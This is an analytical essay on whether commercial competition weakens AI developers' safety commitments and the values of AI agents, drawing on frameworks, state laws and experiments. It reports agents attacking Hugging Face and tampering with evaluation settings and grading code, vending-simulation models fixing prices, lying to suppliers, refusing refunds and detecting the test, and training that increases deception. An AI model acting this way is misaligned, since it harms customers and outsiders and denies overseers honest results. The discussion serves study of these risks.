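OpenAI added a narrower clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival.

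Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires an 8, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could then lower its requirement to 4 if it judged that the extra risk was small. Every developer with the same clause could do the same, so one careless developer could lower the standard for the whole industry. The clause limits the fall because a developer that follows it can't be the first to cut or go as low as the worst developer, but Google's condition has no such floor.

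Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its policy. According to Tech Trenches' critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the new version replaced the commitment that could have stopped a release with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, sets of goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. The essay quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that the company no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He called the change a renewed commitment to safety, since one company's pause achieves little while the others continue.

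This is the best evidence that competition weakens costly commitments, because the company that dropped the promise named competition as the reason. The change is smaller than it looks, since the 2024 exception already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards once a rival had moved ahead without any. Thin margins had little to do with the change, because Anthropic was earning a high gross margin in the first half of 2026 and investors were eager to fund it. Kaplan was worried about falling behind, as in the models of races for a single prize, and even a very profitable developer can have that worry.

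Rivals can also copy one another's good practices. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many of the people Anthropic hires join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The selection argument is mainly about customers and investors, but researchers, who are scarce, can also reward a careful employer by joining it or accepting lower pay.

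Amodei gives no numbers for this effect. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top, because shared pressure from regulators could also explain them. That explanation has some support, since 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish such frameworks. Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence on others when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

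### Slowing down only together

In June 2026 Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should keep the option of slowing AI development. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. The reason, according to Fudan University's account, is that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer.

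By September, Amodei wanted to slow down soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. One was the growing use of AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, described below. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
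3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and had begun working with such evaluators by November. It did not commit to slowing down alone. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination among developers are legally difficult and would need government support. He also argued that coordination would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

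The order of the steps makes sense given Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms can end a dangerous race if each promptly sees when the other stops. Evaluators inside each company could provide that information. METR's experience shows how difficult this will be, because an evaluator has to convince rivals that a developer has stopped without revealing anything that would help them.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different signal, described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Developers would adopt common limits, based partly on how well a newly trained model predicts text, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own measurements in reply, which is unusual between rivals. But the measure covers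 only the first stage of training, so a developer could stay within the limit while improving its models in the second stage, which rewards them for success at writing code and solving problems.

Critics doubt that the companies give up anything by making these offers. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* suggests that calls for international coordination may protect the companies' reputations, since they don't oblige any company to slow down alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether an industry should police itself. He also notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A common limit would benefit the leader if it froze every company's position. That is a reason for governments to set the limits, but it doesn't make Amodei wrong about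 the danger.

### What Anthropic told its investors

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that about 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "are incomplete", that users have got around them and that they may fail again. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts nine items on safety, six of which concern the AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warns it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because the models are getting better at concealing what they are doing.

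Anthropic also told investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A company selling shares has good legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong, so the disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic expects the effect to be large.

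As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Both can hold if the AI builds its successors while people keep control. But if oversight slows the work, a company that expects to lose without self-improvement has a strong reason to want every developer held to the same limits, and a reason to relax its own if they aren't.

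The prospectus leaves out most of the harm to outsiders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that it describes harm as a possible cost to Anthropic, which is what a prospectus is for. He proposes a second document that would show who AI has harmed. It wouldn't make the company pay for the harm, but it would make the harm easier to see, and the legal and reputational penalties for carelessness depend on people noticing it.

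### Developers that paid for caution

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

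OpenAI hasn't published the cost of its pause. For comparison, Anthropic spent about $54 million a day on computing and infrastructure for future models in the first half of 2026. Leaving all of that capacity idle for 11 days would waste about $590 million. OpenAI's pause probably cost less relative to its size, since it covered only the most capable models and the processors could do other work.

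High profits can't explain these pauses, because OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, and its financial slack came from investors. Fear of liability is a more plausible explanation. California didn't sue until November, but OpenAI's lawyers could presumably see a lawsuit coming after the July attack.

OpenAI also had its own research to protect. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A developer whose agents can tamper with their own grades can't tell whether its models are improving. The pauses therefore fit the selection argument better than they first appear to, because under that argument firms will neglect harm to outsiders, and here the agents' behavior threatened OpenAI itself.

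According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. Preventing theft keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but it also protects an asset that cost Anthropic a great deal to make.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, whose contract went to OpenAI, is a better example of a company losing business to keep a value that a customer disliked. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in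 August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

The government left the supplier that refused it, much as the New York car owners left garages that failed their cars. But it was only one of Anthropic's many customers, and by 虎嗅网's figures, the company's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. That growth let the company absorb the loss, though Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. An operator that depended on a single government contract might have given in.

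Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The company's growth shows that a developer can advertise safety and still succeed, but not that safety caused the success. When growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown largely to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. Customers who choose on quality will stay with a careful developer only while its models are good.

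### What failures have cost

In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

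Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also says similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

OpenAI's customers don't seem to have punished it much. Its revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, which began just before the attack became a public concern. Anthropic's revenue grew at about the same rate. Three months of data from two companies is too little to settle the question, and OpenAI might have grown faster without the attack. But a large loss of business should have been visible, since many customers can leave at short notice. The theory predicts that customers will mostly stay when the victim is an outsider,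 as it was here.

A court may impose a larger penalty. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If the state wins, other developers will have to expect to be held liable when weak containment harms outsiders. That would affect future behaviour more than the damages in this case, because the attack did little harm.

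Character.AI, a chatbot companion company, was much less able to withstand its troubles. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

Character.AI's founders had left for Google in 2024, and the company lost part of its audience in late 2025 when it barred minors from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It also competed with far larger companies. For these reasons, the lawsuits may not be what bankrupted it. But the price shows how little may be left for people with claims against a failed company. Shavell described this problem of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of users'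 chats, which were among the company's few remaining assets.

### State laws and the firms they miss

Three American states have passed laws requiring large developers to do some of what they had promised voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent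 audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

These duties apply to every covered developer, so a careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for writing a framework or reporting an accident. But the laws largely let each company decide what its framework contains. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, though the developer may revise it by publishing the new version with a justification. Enforcement makes promises more believable, but it also makes demanding promises riskier than vague ones. If a framework allows a company to lower its safeguards when rivals do, the company doesn't necessarily break the law by lowering them.

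The fines alone are too small to deter the largest developers. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Prompt reporting and audits could matter more, because they make customers, investors and courts more likely to find out about missing safeguards. The audits' effect will depend heavily on whether developers in Illinois can choose their own auditors, as car owners chose their garages.

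Operators that rent their models fall outside all three laws because they don't train models of the required size. Sierra's revenue is also below New York's $500 million threshold. The laws therefore don't apply if such an operator switches off a check on refunds or lets its agent write fake reviews. They are aimed at catastrophes, so they wouldn't have addressed the harms alleged against Character.AI either. California regulates companion chatbots under a separate law.

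Some capable models may also fall outside California's law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so the number of capable models below a fixed threshold grows every year.

A national law could close these gaps or widen them. In November Amodei proposed one that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each developer, and would limit recursive self-improvement and the pace of development. But a bill drafted by Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn, would also have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

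## What happens when AI agents are trained or told to win

None of the three state laws would stop an operator from downloading an open-weight model and training it to sell more. The argument's fourth claim, that competition eventually erodes the values agents act on, depends partly on what such training does. If the messages that win customers tend to be less honest, training can make agents less honest without anyone intending it.

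### Training a model on what sells

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The instructions for all three tasks required the models to stay faithful to the source material.

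A third model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the audience, playing 20 characters in turn, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, the model in training wrote competing pitches, and every character commented on them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the pitch that most characters preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict the characters' comments, so that it can learn why a pitch appealed to them. A training run took only an hour or two on a single processor.

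El and Zou tested each trained model against its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles. A model that had not improved would win 50 per cent of the time. After training with text feedback, Llama won 55.9 per cent of the choices in sales, 54.9 per cent in elections and 52.4 per cent on social media. Qwen won 50.5, 53.0 and 57.5 per cent respectively.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

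| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 (+40%) | 2.28 → 2.60 (+14%) |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69 → 29.87 (+12%) | 23.02 → 24.97 (+8%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 → 7.23 (+27%) | 5.08 → 6.41 (+26%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 (+16%) | 0.98 → 1.37 (+40%) |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 (+189%) | 7.78 → 5.53 (−29%) |

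Nine of the ten rates rose, but the relative increases are large mainly because most of the rates started low. El and Zou write in their abstract that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is a gain in percentage points, while the deception figure is a relative change that amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the one that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent, or about one more pitch per thousand.

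Three pitches per thousand can't explain Llama's extra sales. Even if each one turned an even contest into a certain win, together they would add less than 0.2 points to a gain of 5.9. Honesty therefore seems to sacrifice few sales here, since an operator could have screened out the flagged pitches and kept nearly all of the gain. Disinformation in Qwen's posts is more serious, because it rose by about 31 posts per thousand and, by the same reasoning, could explain up to a fifth of that model's gain.

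The automated checks were crude. For disinformation, GPT-4o flagged any figure that wasn't in the source, so it would flag a true figure that the model being checked had added from its training data and miss a false claim without a number. It caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80. When El and Zou reviewed 100 messages by hand, their labels mostly matched GPT-4o's, but it had missed four of the ten posts they judged to encourage unsafe acts.

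The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18 and 19 per cent, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained model's pitches. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches written by Llama before and after training, and they chose the later version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. The simulated customers were therefore a good guide to first impressions. But these people never received a product, so they couldn't discover that a watch case described as silicone was made of something else, and the experiment had no way for a false claim to lead to a return, a bad review or a lawsuit. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might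 recognise and penalise invented claims.

Both models are also much smaller than those most operators rent. A developer that rents out a model can restrict how customers train it. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Telling agents that the loser will be removed

An operator can also put pressure on an agent through its instructions. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four of that year's leading models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discuss a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told each agent that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". They also told each agent that completing the task came first.

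Another language model scored the answers for flattery, inflammatory tone, exaggerated claims and attacks on other agents. When the task was to write a persuasive essay, the threat raised the average score from 0.27 to 1.18, and factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents behaved better on difficult questions with a definite answer, where errors are easier to prove. On those questions, the score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19, and the share of correct answers fell from 24 to 20 per cent.

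Ma and colleagues then added a judge that commented after each round on qualities such as correctness and clarity. On the essays, the competition score fell to 0.71 and factual accuracy recovered to 0.36. But on the questions with definite answers, the share of correct answers fell from 20 to 10 per cent. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires. Flattery was much more common when the judge favoured certain agents regardless of what they wrote.

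These results show how models respond to instructions. The models didn't change, and without the threat the same four showed little of this behaviour. El and Zou trained their models, which then misrepresented products more often despite instructions to be truthful. An operator can undo the effect of a threatening prompt by deleting it, but has to retrain or replace the model to undo the effect of training.

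Instructions can also restrain agents. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a test of AI managers in which an explicit instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

### Rival vending machines

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has more capable models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. Each model starts with $500 and works on its own to find suppliers, set prices and answer customers' complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money.

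Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in five Arena games in the June 2026 round. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted some of the proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none, and both finished ahead of Fable 5. In one game, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered it as "market stabilization".

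In July, Claude Opus 5 played games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in which each model ran a simulated vending machine. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes one price agreement. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus then matched the price, and Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus for it. Management did not intervene in any of the games.

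If the agreement had held, each model would have kept a gross margin of 30 per cent. Collusion protects operators from the thin margins that the first two claims predict, but customers pay higher prices. Sol restored price competition when it broke the agreement. Because the drinks were identical and sold side by side, every sale of water went to the seller that was one cent cheaper, as in textbook Bertrand competition.

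The next table combines July balances from TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, with conduct reported by TechRepublic. The September rows come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and include conduct from games that the models played alone.

| Arena round | Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | Broke 2 truces, paid $655 in refunds |
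| July | Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | Fixed or tried to fix prices in all six games, broke 11 truces, paid $8.54 in refunds |
| July | Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | Broke 1 truce |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |

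Some of the lies were profitable. In one game that Opus 5.5 played alone, it was buying sodas at $1.35 each but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up deliberately.

But the most dishonest models didn't generally earn the most. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, has the highest average balance for a model playing alone, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, which lied to suppliers, is second with $14,428. A year of play costs $810 in model fees for Astra and $104 for Sol, so Astra's lead shrinks from about $1,090 to about $380 after fees. Honesty probably didn't cause the lead or the higher fees, since Astra differs from Sol in many other ways.

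Comparisons of successive models from one developer also give mixed evidence on whether better behavior lowers earnings. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5.5 didn't collude as Opus 5 had, though it still lied to suppliers, and it earned less than Opus 5 when playing alone. But Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and finished behind it in the June games.

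The models may also have acted as they did partly because they knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered withholding a payment because the customers weren't real. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, recognised the test and remembered the paper describing it. Fable 5.2 suspected that customer complaints were exam questions, placed only small orders and finished twelfth. A model may behave worse than it would in a real shop if it thinks nobody can be hurt, or better if it thinks examiners are watching.

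### When more sophisticated agents overload a shared resource

Competition can also make things worse for everyone even when no agent is dishonest. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that share a resource with limited capacity, like seven electric cars sharing a few charging points. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back, without knowing the capacity or the number of other agents. If too many try at once, the resource overloads.

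In the simplest population, each agent flips a coin weighted so that average use equals capacity. Johnson then made the population more sophisticated by giving the agents different small language models and letting them learn from results and form groups.

When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, the sophisticated populations overloaded it more often than the coin-flippers did. When it had more room, their overloads fell almost to zero. This happened because agents with similar habits tend to act together, typically splitting into two opposing groups of three with one agent left over. Three agents acting together overload two charging points but fit within five. Johnson therefore recommends identical cheap software for seven cars sharing two charging points, and different models that learn for seven cars sharing five.

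The coin-flippers have an advantage because Johnson sets their coin's odds using the capacity and the number of agents. Even so, by the binomial formula, seven of them would overload two charging points in about 32 per cent of rounds and five charging points in about 36 per cent.

Johnson also found that some agents did very well while the system failed. At a capacity of one, the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, but agents that followed their model's forecast won 84.2 per cent of the time. An agent also wins if it holds back during an overload, so most of these wins probably came from holding back.

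Johnson's main experiment used very small models, with at most 410 million parameters. He reports that when Mori and colleagues put GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the same game, the larger models did worse. This is a problem of coordination rather than eroded values. Even honest agents could cause it if one operator's agents all queried a parcel carrier's system at the same moment.

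### A test with customers who come back

Of these experiments, El and Zou's supports the fourth claim most directly, because training for success increased deception that nobody had asked for. But the increase was small and inconsistent, and came from a single round of training. The Arena games show that current models will lie and collude when nothing punishes them. They don't show that this conduct spreads, because a model's balance doesn't affect which models enter the next game. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, by contrast, altered copies of profitable agents replaced the agents that failed.

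The vending simulation also lacks penalties for being caught. According to Fable 5.2's recollection of the paper, each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity. If little else determines demand, a shopper who is refused a refund buys just as much the next day. Opus 5 wrote in one game that ignoring refund emails had no clear penalty. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, or 1.5 per cent of its final balance, so they would pay for themselves if they kept even a few customers from leaving.

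A better test would let customers remember past dealings and post reviews for other customers to read. It would also let cheated suppliers refuse further orders, and charge agents fines for price-fixing and damages for harm to outsiders. Agents that ran out of money would have to close and leave any remaining damages unpaid, so that the test included what Shavell calls judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for all the harm they cause. Researchers could add these penalties one at a time and copy the most profitable agents into the next round, to see whether honest agents became more or less common. They could also use the results to estimate how often customers discover misconduct, which the reputation condition depends on.

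Andon Labs has begun something closer to this with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up businesses and run them in the real world, where customers can complain, demand refunds or sue. As of December 2026, the 15 businesses it listed had together made 12 sales and lost about $2,700. Twelve sales are far too few to show whether honesty makes more money than deception. If 30 per cent of honestly treated customers came back and 20 per cent of deceived ones did, detecting the difference reliably would take about 300 customers in each group.

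## Selection among the agents themselves

Training can make a single model less honest, but the argument's fourth claim is about what happens over years. Competition can erode agents' values over that time only if the agents that earn the most leave more descendants than the rest. Hendrycks argued that they will, relying on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others.

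AI agents can multiply in at least four ways, and the conditions mean something different in each. Fine-tuning here means extra training of a finished model.

| How agents multiply | What varies | What carries over | Who decides how many there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Nothing, unless someone changes the instructions | The whole model | The firm that runs the copies |
| Fine-tuning | Behaviour learned in the extra training | Most of the original model | The firm that does the training |
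| Purchase | Rival products | Whatever the seller keeps in its next version | Customers, through what they buy |
| Building successors | Designs that models propose | Any code, data or methods the new model reuses | The developer that allots the computing |

Ten million exact copies of one model aren't evolving, however well they sell, because they don't vary. Fine-tuning supplies variation, but an operator's fine-tuned agent often has no descendants, because when the developer releases a better base model, the operator reuses its data to fine-tune that model instead of building on the old agent. Good sales lead to descendants only indirectly, by giving the developer money and a reason to build something similar, and the developer then decides what to build.

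### Breeding or natural selection

In one of Hendrycks's examples, an agent with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught", so the second does better whenever an undetected crime is profitable. Firms then copy the agent that does better. Hendrycks also expected agents that are hard to switch off to outlast easier ones.

In 2025 the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this prediction, because dog breeding also meets them. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so in many breeds the meek dogs were the fittest. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich call AI domesticated because people still choose which models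 to develop, approve and release, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild with slightly altered copies of itself.

They point to other differences from natural selection. Engineers have some idea of what a change to a model will do, whereas genetic mutations are random. Developers also borrow from one another, so a model can have traits from several companies' earlier models, while natural selection works best on separate family lines that change in small steps.

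Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition could override what the breeders want. They reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while firms and countries competed. But they credit regulation, liability and customers' concern for safety, so these examples only show what competition can do under good rules. They also acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well. Breeders also worked for centuries without knowing about DNA, and some of their new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

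Boudry and Friederich argue only that selfishness and a drive for dominance won't appear by default while people do the selecting. A domesticated animal can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs are, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger. They call this "going feral", the term for domestic animals that escape and breed on their own.

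Biologists have since made much the same distinction. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want human control over the reproduction of AI to be centralised and complete. Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the world is further from the ecosystem scenario than they suggest.

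Hendrycks and his critics mostly disagree about whether firms that choose agents under competitive pressure still control which agents are selected. If a firm that refuses law-breaking agents loses its customers to one that accepts them, it has little control. This is less of a problem for accuracy, which customers reward, than for avoiding harm to outsiders, which may lose a firm business.

### When breeders can't see the trait

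A dog breeder can see whether a dog bites, but a firm choosing between models sees test scores, sales and a sample of conversations, so it may select models that look honest, whether or not they are. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model that hides its selfishness to get through selection must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also argue that for deception to evolve gradually, each generation would have to be slightly worse than the last without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

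Selection by score favours whatever raises the score, so it can favour a misleading trait even in a model with no hidden motive. El and Zou's sales models became slightly less truthful when training rewarded only popularity.

Eicher (2026) isolated this effect in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. In the simulation, a model is a bundle of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value to the world. Models that score well leave more copies, while true value has no direct influence. Beliefs that scored well but did harm rose from an expected 25 per cent of all beliefs to about 35 per cent when scores had no relation to value, and disappeared when scores tracked value perfectly. In another version, one group of harmful beliefs scored as well as the most beneficial ones. Once that group made up 30 per cent of the starting beliefs, the surviving models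 had, on average, no value to the world. Replacing old test questions and improving the evaluators together reduced the harm, which is roughly the response that Boudry and Friederich expect from designers. However, designers have to keep making these changes and know what they are missing.

The problem becomes harder when models design their own successors. AI models already drive some of Anthropic's research. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models the extreme case, in which each AI program designs its own descendants and people decide only how much computing power each program gets, which is its fitness.

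Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. A program may design successors worse than itself, and the fitness of the whole line can fall to zero. A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants design their own descendants, which its own performance may not reveal.

Harris proves that fitness does rise to the highest reachable level if it also has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness the line has already reached. The second condition isn't far-fetched, since a developer that stores its old models and can go back to them has something similar.

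Reliable selection helps only if people reward the right thing. Suppose a program can earn up to 8 units of computing by being capable and up to 2 more by misleading the people who judge it. Under Harris's conditions, the population approaches 10 units, with both capability and deception at their maximum. An honest program with 8 units becomes rarer relative to an equally capable one that also deceives. This assumes that deception does not reduce capability and that the two traits evolve independently. If deceptive programs were worse at their work, selection could not maximize both traits.

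Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined task, because charm doesn't help a program pass an automatic test. Harris acknowledges that a program can still look for loopholes in the test. The model also leaves out the main safeguard in the domestication argument, which is that people notice bad trends and respond to them.

### An economy whose machines build machines

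Prices could in principle select for machines that serve people well, since a machine that serves people badly should sell for less. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) examine this possibility in a model economy where machines produce both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine has to replace itself every period. Its software fixes how many new machines it makes, all with the same software, before it makes consumer goods. People own the fixed supply of electricity and decide how much each machine gets, but they can't edit the software.

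Suppose a machine makes two units of output. In the efficient economy it makes one copy of itself and one unit of consumer goods, so the number of machines stays constant. Now a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 copies and 0.99 units of goods. If buyers can't tell the two types apart, both get the same amount of electricity, and the faulty type grows by 1 per cent a generation.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop the error from spreading. Suppose the market values faulty machines at nothing, and a normal machine's 1 unit of goods only just covers its electricity bill. A firm that runs a faulty machine can sell only 0.99 units of goods, which doesn't cover the same bill, so it does better to leave the machine unplugged, and the error dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy is stable at such prices. But transparency alone doesn't guarantee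 these prices. If faulty and normal machines both sell for the price of one unit of consumer goods, firms don't care which they make, and the faulty type spreads even though buyers can identify it.

In the case that Ely and Szentes consider realistic, buyers see only a noisy estimate of how many copies a machine's maker produced. Suppose the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. Normal machines then give readings between 0.9 and 1.1. In the efficient economy every machine is normal, so buyers pay the same for any reading in that range. Suppose also that they are as strict as possible and destroy everything outside it. A type's growth is then

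growth per generation = copies made × chance of passing as normal

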